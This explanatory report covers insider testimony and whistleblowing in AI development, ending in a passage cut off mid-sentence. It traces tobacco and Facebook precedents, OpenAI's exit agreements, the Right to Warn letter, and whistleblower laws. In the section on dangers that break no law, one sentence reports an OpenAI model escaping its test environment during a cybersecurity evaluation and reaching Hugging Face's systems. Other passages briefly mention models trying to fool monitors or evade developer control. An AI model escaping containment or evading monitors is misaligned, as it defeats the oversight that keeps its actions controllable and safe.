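# Insider testimony about AI development: what former employees have said in public, how the media carried it, and what it changed

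## What is insider testimony about AI, and where did the practice come from?

Insider testimony about AI is what current or former employees, contractors and board members of AI companies tell the public about how those companies build, test and use their systems. Most of the testimony since 2020 concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some insiders have posted resignation letters on social media, others have spoken on podcasts or to newspapers, and a few have testified before the United States Senate. The largest case so far is that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

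Insider testimony is older than the AI industry. Insiders had already spoken publicly about tobacco and social media companies, and those disputes developed the route many AI insiders now consider, which involves a lawyer, a set of documents, a news programme and a legislative committee.

### What outsiders cannot see

Insiders matter because the developer holds most of the facts. A company that trains a frontier model knows what data went into it, what the safety tests found, and what its staff do with the model before its release. Outsiders can test the released product, but for the rest they depend largely on what the developer chooses to publish, often in a "system card", the report that accompanies a new model.

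The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is especially wide for models used inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) listed what outsiders would need to know about these models, including how long a model works without a person steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how much computing power goes to internal models, who has access to them, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how the developer has used a model and expects to use it. Neither specifies which facts about internal use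 a developer must disclose or make public.

Developers volunteer some of this information. Anthropic has reported that its staff became about four times as productive, on average, with its Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to debug the training of new Codex versions. But the companies chose which facts to publish, and readers can't tell what they left out. Outside inspectors can find things the developer missed. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

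Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since details of internal work could help competitors or help attackers get around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that public summaries, with fuller reports to regulators and trusted auditors, would address most of these concerns. They concede that this may not fully work for practices that would damage a developer's reputation. Companies have the most reason to withhold information about those practices, and an insider may be the only person outside management who can provide it.

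The law professor Sonia Katyal made a similar argument before the current generation of models existed. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she observed that companies own many of the algorithms that make decisions about people, and that this shields the algorithms from scrutiny. She proposed whistleblower protection as one remedy. Her example was Christopher Wylie, who in 2018 described how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, and who risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

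An insider's knowledge has gaps. An engineer on one team may know little about another team's work, and a former employee cannot report firsthand on decisions made after they left.

### Five forms of disclosure

An insider who decides to speak can do so in several ways, which differ in audience, proof and danger.

| Form | Who hears it | What proof comes with it | What the speaker risks |
|---|---|---|---|
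| Leaked document | A journalist first, then the public | The document itself, though the leaker chose which pages to take | Dismissal, or a suit for theft or breach of confidentiality, if the employer identifies the source |
| Resignation statement | Colleagues, social media followers, reporters | Usually only the speaker's position and reputation | A dispute over any agreement not to criticise the company, and damage to future job prospects |
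| Broadcast interview | A mass audience | The speaker's word, plus whatever the producers have confirmed | Loss of anonymity, and a suit over confidential information |
| Formal complaint to an agency | Officials, often in confidence | Documents and a detailed account tied to a particular law | Retaliation if the employer finds out, with legal protection in some cases |
| Sworn testimony | A legislature or court, and often the public | An oath, exhibits and answers to hostile questions | Prosecution for a knowing lie |

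A resignation statement is the easiest of these to make and usually proves the least. A complaint to an agency can carry far more evidence, but the public may never learn the outcome, since agencies often refuse to confirm that they are investigating. Sworn testimony has its own advantage, because a court can sometimes compel a witness to answer despite a contract that requires silence. Insiders therefore tend to combine these forms. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee whose case is discussed below, used four of them within about a month.

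### Allegations and warnings

Much confusion about insiders comes from treating two kinds of claim as one. One kind, an allegation of misconduct, concerns something that has already happened, such as a company hiding a test result or telling investors something false. Records of it should exist, and a regulator or reporter who obtains them can often establish whether the insider is right.

If a former employee warns that a future AI system could escape human control, the company's files can show what people there believed, but they can't confirm or refute the prediction. For example, an email in which senior engineers put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten would prove that they held that view, and perhaps that the company had told the public something more reassuring. It would not show whether the estimate was right.

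Many statements by AI insiders contain both an allegation and a forecast. "The company is not ready for what it is building" includes a claim about present preparations and a forecast about the next system. Documents could test only the claim about preparations, and proving it would not prove the forecast. This limits what the older cases can teach, because the two best-known precedents were almost entirely about allegations. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer since the early 1950s, so the tobacco insider of 1995 had to show what his employer knew and did, not that cigarettes were dangerous.

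### Jeffrey Wigand and the interview CBS held back

That insider was Jeffrey Wigand, head of research at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest tobacco company in the United States. The company fired him in March 1993, and he signed a confidentiality agreement to receive his severance benefits. Six months later it sued him, alleging that he had broken the agreement by discussing his severance terms with another executive, and suspended his severance and health insurance. He signed a tougher agreement in November and got the benefits back, according to the chronology in Frontline's *anatomy of a decision*. The insurance mattered because one of his daughters had spina bifida.

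Lowell Bergman, a producer at the CBS programme "60 Minutes", met Wigand in early 1994 and first hired him as a consultant, for about $12,000, to interpret another tobacco company's papers. On August 3, 1995, Wigand gave an interview about his own former employer, Brown & Williamson. He alleged that the company had used a cancer-causing flavouring in pipe tobacco and scrapped plans for a safer cigarette, and that its chief executive had lied to Congress by testifying that nicotine is not addictive.

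CBS's lawyers stopped the story because they feared a claim of tortious interference, in this case that CBS had induced Wigand to break his contract. Truth is a defence against a libel suit, but it might not have helped against this claim, because the wrong would lie in how CBS obtained the information. A lawyer for a media-supported defence group told Shepard for *Fighting Back* (1996) that no such claim had ever prevailed against a published story. But CBS had paid Wigand for the earlier consulting, promised to protect him financially in a libel suit, and assured him that it would not air the interview without his permission, and a court might have seen these as inducements.

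CBS also had money at stake in the decision. It was about to complete a $5.4 billion sale to Westinghouse, and its rival ABC had just agreed to pay Philip Morris's legal fees, about $15 million, to end a suit over a tobacco report. The CBS chairman's son ran another cigarette company, Lorillard, and was under investigation for possible perjury before Congress. A CBS spokesman said that the sale had played no part in the decision. The report was also unfinished, and Bergman told Shepard that he had wanted another month or two to corroborate Wigand's account. Frontline dates the final decision to October 2, while Shepard dates it to early November.

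CBS broadcast a cut version on November 12 without naming Wigand, and five days later the New York *Daily News* identified him. Brown & Williamson sued him on November 21 for theft, fraud and breach of contract, and a Kentucky judge ordered him not to discuss confidential documents. But Mississippi was suing the tobacco industry for the cost of treating sick smokers, and a judge there ruled that the state's lawyers could question Wigand despite the Kentucky order, according to PBS's tobacco timeline. He gave a sworn deposition on November 29, and the *Wall Street Journal* published it on January 26, 1996. The sworn account made the interview safe to air, and CBS ran it in full on February 4. By then other outlets had reported the most important parts of what he had to say.

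The legal consequences for the industry were enormous, but it is hard to say how many of them Wigand caused. Mississippi had filed its suit in May 1994, and four more states had sued before the February broadcast. Internal Brown & Williamson papers had reached the *New York Times* in May 1994, and Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine, had put a large collection of them online in July 1995. When a Florida jury awarded a smoker $750,000 in August 1996, one juror said that the released documents had influenced the decision. Wigand's testimony added to this evidence and helped people interpret it. The National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand* profile reports that he is credited as the key witness in successful suits against the industry, but this description understates the papers' role.

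In June 1997 the tobacco companies and the state attorneys general announced a $368.5 billion deal. One condition was that Brown & Williamson drop its suit against Wigand. The deal needed legislation, and the companies abandoned it in April 1998 when a Senate committee approved a harsher bill. Later that year 52 state and territory attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies. It imposed annual payments with no end date and banned cartoons in cigarette advertising, among other limits described in the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. It also required the industry to open its documents to the public, according to *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The agreement and separate deals in four states totaled $246 billion.

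The Food and Drug Administration issued rules on the sale and advertising of tobacco in 1996, the year of the broadcast. Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* explains that the Supreme Court struck them down in 2000 because Congress had never given the agency that authority, and that Congress granted it only in 2009. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation in September 1999 after five years. The investigation had led to one misdemeanour conviction, of a small California company. None of the executives whose testimony had prompted the perjury inquiry was convicted. On the same day, the department filed a civil racketeering suit against the industry. The Los Angeles Times judged in *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999) that the government's best argument would probably be the companies' own documents.

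### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on Civic Integrity, a team that dealt with risks to elections. The company dissolved the team after the 2020 election and moved its work to other units. Haugen concluded that Facebook would not invest enough to keep its platform from being dangerous. She secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and left in May 2021. In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she said she wanted to take out enough "that no one can question that this is real."

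Haugen released her material in nearly the reverse order from Wigand. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories from the documents in September 2021, while she was still anonymous. That month her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. She revealed her name on "60 Minutes" on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5. The complaints turned a public concern into a securities case by alleging that Facebook's executives had told investors and Congress things that its own researchers' findings contradicted. They also gave her legal protection that Wigand had lacked, because federal law bars companies from forbidding employees to take internal documents to the SEC.

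Most of the charges were already known by the time of the interview. According to Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021), the broadcast added a name and a face, along with the credibility of someone who had worked on the problem and still said she loved the company.

Facebook could hardly deny that the documents were real, so the argument was about what they meant. One internal study contained an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech on Facebook. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, replied that the prevalence of hate speech was 0.05% and falling, a figure reported in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The two numbers do not conflict, because the first is the share of hate speech that Facebook acts on and the second is the share of content users see that is hate speech.

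The dispute over Instagram, which Facebook owns, was more fundamental. In the company's research, 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Instagram's spokesperson replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, girls who struggled with the issue said the app made things better rather than worse. The documents proved that the company had these findings, but not that Instagram caused the harm, because the findings relied on the girls' own reports.

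Some consequences came quickly. After the newspaper stories, and the week before the interview, Facebook postponed a version of Instagram for younger children. Haugen's documents had also gone to the attorneys general of five states, although NPR (2021) reported that it was unclear whether they or the SEC would act. In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general sued the company, by then renamed Meta, on behalf of investors, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced a consumer protection investigation.

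Congress moved far more slowly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Haugen, later sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, but left out the "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to protect young users from harm, which senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August, almost five years after the hearing, a Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's bill, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

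The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, a broad law on online platforms, in 2022. Haugen had urged the European Parliament to close loopholes in it. Her disclosures may have affected its final terms, but they cannot have prompted the law, because the European Commission proposed it in December 2020, months before she left Facebook.

### The AI cases, 2020 to 2026

Few AI insiders have disclosed nearly as many documents as Haugen did. The table lists the main cases, with each claim as the speaker made it.

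| Name | Date | Employer | Medium | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | December 2020 | Google | Social media posts | Google fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models |
| Blake Lemoine | June 2022 | Google | Newspaper interview | The chatbot LaMDA was sentient |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Google | Newspaper interview | AI could surpass human intelligence sooner than expected and become dangerous |
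| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Resignation statement | Safety had lost out to new products |
| Helen Toner | May 2024 | OpenAI (board) | Podcast | The chief executive, Sam Altman, withheld information from the board |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | OpenAI | Newspaper interview and open letter | OpenAI was racing recklessly towards human-level AI |
| Unnamed insiders | July 2024 | OpenAI | Complaint to the SEC | Staff agreements unlawfully discouraged reports to regulators |
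| William Saunders | September 2024 | OpenAI | Senate testimony | Security gaps would have let engineers steal its most advanced models |
| Suchir Balaji | October 2024 | OpenAI | Newspaper interview | OpenAI broke copyright law in training its models |
| Steven Adler | January 2025 | OpenAI | Social media posts | The race to human-level AI is a very risky gamble |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | OpenAI | Newspaper essay | Advertising in ChatGPT would create a motive to manipulate users |
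| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | Public resignation | AI could cause human extinction, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is acting responsibly |

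## What can speaking out cost an insider, and what does the law protect?

Eight of the twelve AI cases listed above concerned OpenAI, and until May 2024 that company gave its departing staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet. It paid employees partly in "units", which worked much like shares. Employees earned their units in instalments, and the units they had earned were called "vested". Because OpenAI was a private company, they could sell vested units only in a tender offer, when the company let current and former staff sell. The units often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Vox reported that staff tended to assume a company could no more take back vested equity than wages it had already paid.

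### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

An employee who resigned from OpenAI in early 2024 received a letter and a contract. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units." In the contract, called a General Release, the company offered nothing for signing except the vested units, which the employee had earned before resigning.

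In return, the employee dropped almost every legal claim arising from their time at the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. They agreed to keep OpenAI's proprietary information confidential at all times, and the contract defined that information broadly enough to include policies, staffing and forecasts. They also agreed not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.

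The employee also had to keep the terms of the contract secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. This made the other promises more effective, because a reporter could not tell whether a former safety researcher was silent out of contentment or because of a signed contract.

The contract still allowed former employees to give information to a state or federal agency and to obey a court order, but it made no exception for speaking to a journalist.

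### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. He stood to lose about $2 million in equity, according to TIME, and guessed at the time that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

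The public learned of the terms on May 17, 2024. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that the exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and that anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media for the provision on cancelling equity and wrote that he had not known about it.

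Vox published a second story on May 22, this time with documents showing that OpenAI had put considerable pressure on departing employees to sign their exit papers. Most of them signed. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

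After one former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign, OpenAI changed its threat. It had told him that it could cancel his units, but now it said that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might never have been able to sell them. The new threat was also consistent with Altman's assurance that the company had never clawed back anyone's equity.

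The documents made Altman's apology harder to accept. He had signed the founding papers, dated April 10, 2023, of the company that held staff equity. Under those papers, departing employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days, and the company had complete discretion over who could sell. Altman's signature doesn't show whether he had read these clauses. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

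OpenAI backed down on May 23, telling former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). It promised not to enforce terms that barred former employees from disparaging the company or soliciting its staff and clients, and to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. This may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees rather than all. On tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price and that the company did not expect this to change.

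Kwon's message suggests that OpenAI had started to look at the clause before the first story appeared. But the company dropped it six days after that story and apologised for "only changing this language now". Publication almost certainly determined the timing. The charge was also unusually easy to prove, because it concerned the wording of a contract that Vox had.

By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo never lost his equity, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity in September 2026 by leaving after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company's stock vests only after six months.

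### A right to warn

Twelve days after the memo, on June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

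Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, since governments did not yet oversee them effectively. Broad confidentiality agreements prevented these employees from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. The letter asked developers to accept four principles:

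1. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by holding back vested equity.
2. It should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take their concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
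4. It should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request was the most ambitious, because it covered information that employees had promised to keep secret. The signatories limited it by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Much depends on who decides whether a process is adequate, which the letter did not specify. A company could consider its own hotline adequate while an employee who distrusted the company did not.

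In a reply quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems. It also welcomed debate about the technology and pointed to an anonymous hotline for its staff. A company hotline falls well short of the second request, which asked for a route to regulators and to an outside body.

Platformer also noted that the letter made few specific allegations, and suggested that the confidentiality agreements might be the reason. That is plausible but hard to check, because someone barred by contract from revealing more will say the same things in public as someone who has nothing more to reveal.

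### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, a group of unnamed OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's contracts. In a letter obtained by The Washington Post, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate it even if the company never goes to court. The rule is useful to AI insiders because a developer that misleads its investors about safety may have violated securities law, even if creating the danger was legal.

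The General Release that OpenAI used in 2024 supports the complaint better on whistleblower awards than on disclosure to regulators. One paragraph barred departing employees from disclosing proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent and made no exception for regulators. But under an earlier paragraph, nothing in the contract stopped employees from giving information to a state or federal agency. Employees did waive any monetary recovery if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and a departing employee could easily have read the waiver as covering such an award. The SEC has fined other companies for making departing staff give up these awards. The complaint also covered OpenAI's other agreements with its staff, so this contract alone cannot settle it.

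OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman about the contracts that year. When Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, his office cited that letter as background.

### Dangers that break no law

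American employers can generally dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. A whistleblower therefore needs a statute that covers who is speaking, what they disclose and whom they tell, and no single federal law covers every case.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes gaps in the law that leave AI workers exposed. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it covers only government employees. Federal protection for private-sector workers usually covers only reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal acts. Workers in some dangerous industries, such as nuclear energy and aviation, have clearer protection (Smulison, *The Future of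 AI Regulation*).

Few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be, so a worried researcher will often have no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown flaw, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three writers, who want Congress to pass stronger protection, think it is unclear whether current law would have covered an employee who had foreseen the incident and warned a government body.

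California has closed part of this gap. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and CalMatters (2025) reported that its whistleblower provisions apply to workers who assess the risk of critical safety incidents. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) allows these workers to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the developer has broken no law. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

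SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. An engineer who builds training software and happens to see an alarming result probably does not qualify, and the text does not mention contractors or former staff. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protections also apply only to employees whose contracts fall under California law. Engineers outside the safety teams can still use California's older whistleblower law, but it protects only reports of illegal conduct.

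The statute gives fairly strong protection to the workers it does cover. Developers may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the listed recipients. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. A worker who sues has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies, and outsiders have little way to tell which account is right.

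Grassley's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would reach much further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might allow someone to steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Read strictly, that last ground would require a researcher who reported a frightening test result to also have a reason to think the company was handling it badly. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. They would complain first to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights, so much of the release that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign would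 be unenforceable.

Grassley's bill and its House counterpart were both still pending in September 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress has to pass each year. Sayidali and colleagues regard this as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own whistleblower protections.

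The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many listed fields, and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act from August 2026. The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers a wider range of concerns about AI. It protects workers who report a concern because they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken a law.

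| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Does it protect speaking to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | No |
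| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, members or committees of Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act | No |
| European Union, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, contractors' staff, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer or a competent authority | Yes, under Article 15, if earlier reports brought no proper action in time, or if the person reasonably believes that the public faces imminent or manifest danger or that an authority would be no use or would expose them to retaliation |
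| United Kingdom, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees and other workers, including agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health, safety or the environment, miscarriages of justice, and cover-ups | The employer, a regulator prescribed for the subject, a lawyer, and others on stricter terms | Yes, if the worker meets extra conditions |

### A test result on television

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model gives usable help with making a dangerous virus, far beyond what its predecessor could do. The developer has broken no law, but it plans to release the model behind a filter that the researcher considers weak. The researcher describes this finding in a television interview.

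In San Francisco, SB 53 would not protect the researcher for giving the interview. The developer could dismiss the researcher and sue for breach of confidentiality. SB 53 would forbid retaliation if the researcher took the same finding to the state attorney general, provided that risk assessment was part of the job and the researcher had reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic. The researcher would have a stronger case if the developer had publicly described the model as safe. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the researcher might then also be reporting an offence.

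But the public might not hear about the finding, because reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but only has to publish an annual summary, starting in 2027, with names removed.

New York law protects private-sector workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only if they tell a supervisor or a public body. It would not protect a worker who raised the danger in a media interview.

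The federal bill would not protect the interview either, but it would protect the same words if the researcher gave them to any committee of Congress or in testimony for a congressional investigation. Committees often televise their hearings, so if a senator invited the researcher to testify, millions of people could watch and the bill would still bar the employer from punishing the testimony.

In the European Union, protection would depend partly on the country, because the directive sets only a minimum. It covers reports about breaches of EU law, including breaches that are very likely to occur, so the test result might have to point to such a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the researcher might reasonably believe that releasing the model with a weak filter would break that duty. Article 15 of the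 directive could then cover the interview if the researcher had first reported the matter to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. Going straight to television would require reasonable grounds to believe that one of the exceptions in the table applied, such as an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

French law goes further than the directive. The Sapin II law of 2016, as amended in 2022, also protects people who disclose a threat or harm to the general interest, so a researcher in Paris would not need to point to a breach. Conditions much like those in Article 15 would still apply to the interview.

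In London the researcher would not need to point to a breach either, but the law would protect the interview only under certain conditions. The researcher must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be speaking for personal gain, so a paid interview would be risky. Going to a broadcaster must also be reasonable in the circumstances. Unless the problem is exceptionally serious, the researcher must already have told the employer or a regulator, or must reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up. British tribunals have read "likely" in this law to mean more probable than not, so a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5% would have to argue that people are already in danger, even though actual harm is improbable.

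### Should the law protect going public?

Neither of the two American texts protects disclosures to the press. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed that the federal bill also protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The proposal is close to the European rule and to the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter.

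The case for the change is that an official may be unable to act on a danger that breaks no law. The most useful thing an insider can do then may be to persuade the public that lawmakers should write one, and that requires speaking publicly.

There is also a serious case against protecting disclosures to the press. A company can't recover information after a broadcast, and a detailed description of a dangerous test result could help someone repeat it. An agency can check a claim in confidence, but a mistaken claim on television may harm a company before anyone corrects it. Protecting press disclosures only as a last resort answers much of this objection. But the whistleblower must then guess whether an earlier report has "failed" or a danger is "imminent", and a court may not decide whether they were right until long after they have lost their job.

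AIWI also proposes a ban, modeled on the SEC's rule, on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage protected reports. The bill already makes waivers of its own rights unenforceable, but the ban might still be useful. Most employees leaving OpenAI signed when they had a week to decide and a large part of their wealth at risk, and a clause can frighten someone who does not know that no court would enforce it.

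### What happened to thirty earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at how whistleblowers in other fields had fared. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, they spent one and a half to three hours reading interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the employer and the outcome.

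Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67% of the whistleblowers, and 43 to 57% suffered damage to their careers. These are ranges because some information was missing, and the lower figures include only cases where the sources confirmed the harm. Four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40% of the whistleblowers from reporting, but only 13% reported anonymously.

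In at least 87% of the 30 cases, the whistleblower appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside others. Money played some part in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. Whistleblowers have an incentive to claim moral motives, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what colleagues in the same position had done. They also cite an earlier study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though they stood to receive 15 to 25% of whatever the government recovered.

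Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% had done so by their last report. Kokotajlo followed a similar path from OpenAI's governance staff to an open letter. This pattern suggests that a law covering only internal reports would stop protecting many people once they went outside.

The sample is weak evidence of how often whistleblowers typically suffer retaliation. Famous cases may be famous partly because the employer behaved badly, which would raise the retaliation figure. The lists also leave out people whose reports were ignored and people who saw something but stayed silent, so the study can't show which protections would have persuaded the silent ones to speak. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Even if the lists were representative, 17 confirmed cases of retaliation out of only 30 would be consistent with a true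 rate from about 39% to 73%.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office with legal protection, anonymous reporting and advice for people who are unsure whether to come forward. They also want whistleblowers to be paid a reward, perhaps 10 to 30% of the penalty, as at the SEC. The evidence for rewards comes mainly from the economics literature, because few people in the sample had a reward available to them.

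Rewards of this kind would work less well in AI than in finance. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so even if California adopted the SEC's rate, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 per violation. By comparison, Kokotajlo put about $2 million at risk. And if a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, there is no penalty for the whistleblower to share.

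## What did insiders allege between 2020 and 2025, and how much was borne out?

Outsiders could often check what AI insiders said about their employers' conduct, and several of those claims proved right. Outsiders have had much less success checking the same people's predictions about where AI is heading. Even a simple question about conduct can stay unsettled for years, as one did in the first major case, at Google.

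### Timnit Gebru and the paper on language models

On December 2, 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. Her managers had told her to retract a paper she had recently co-written on the risks of large language models, the technology behind Google's search engine and later ChatGPT.

Her posts contained little proof, but others soon supplied some. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a coauthor, gave reporters a draft of the paper, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the four risks the draft described. Training ever larger models used a great deal of energy and money. The models learned from more text than anyone could check for racist or sexist content. Companies were investing in them at the expense of systems that might actually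 understand language. Because the models wrote fluently, people could easily use them to deceive others.

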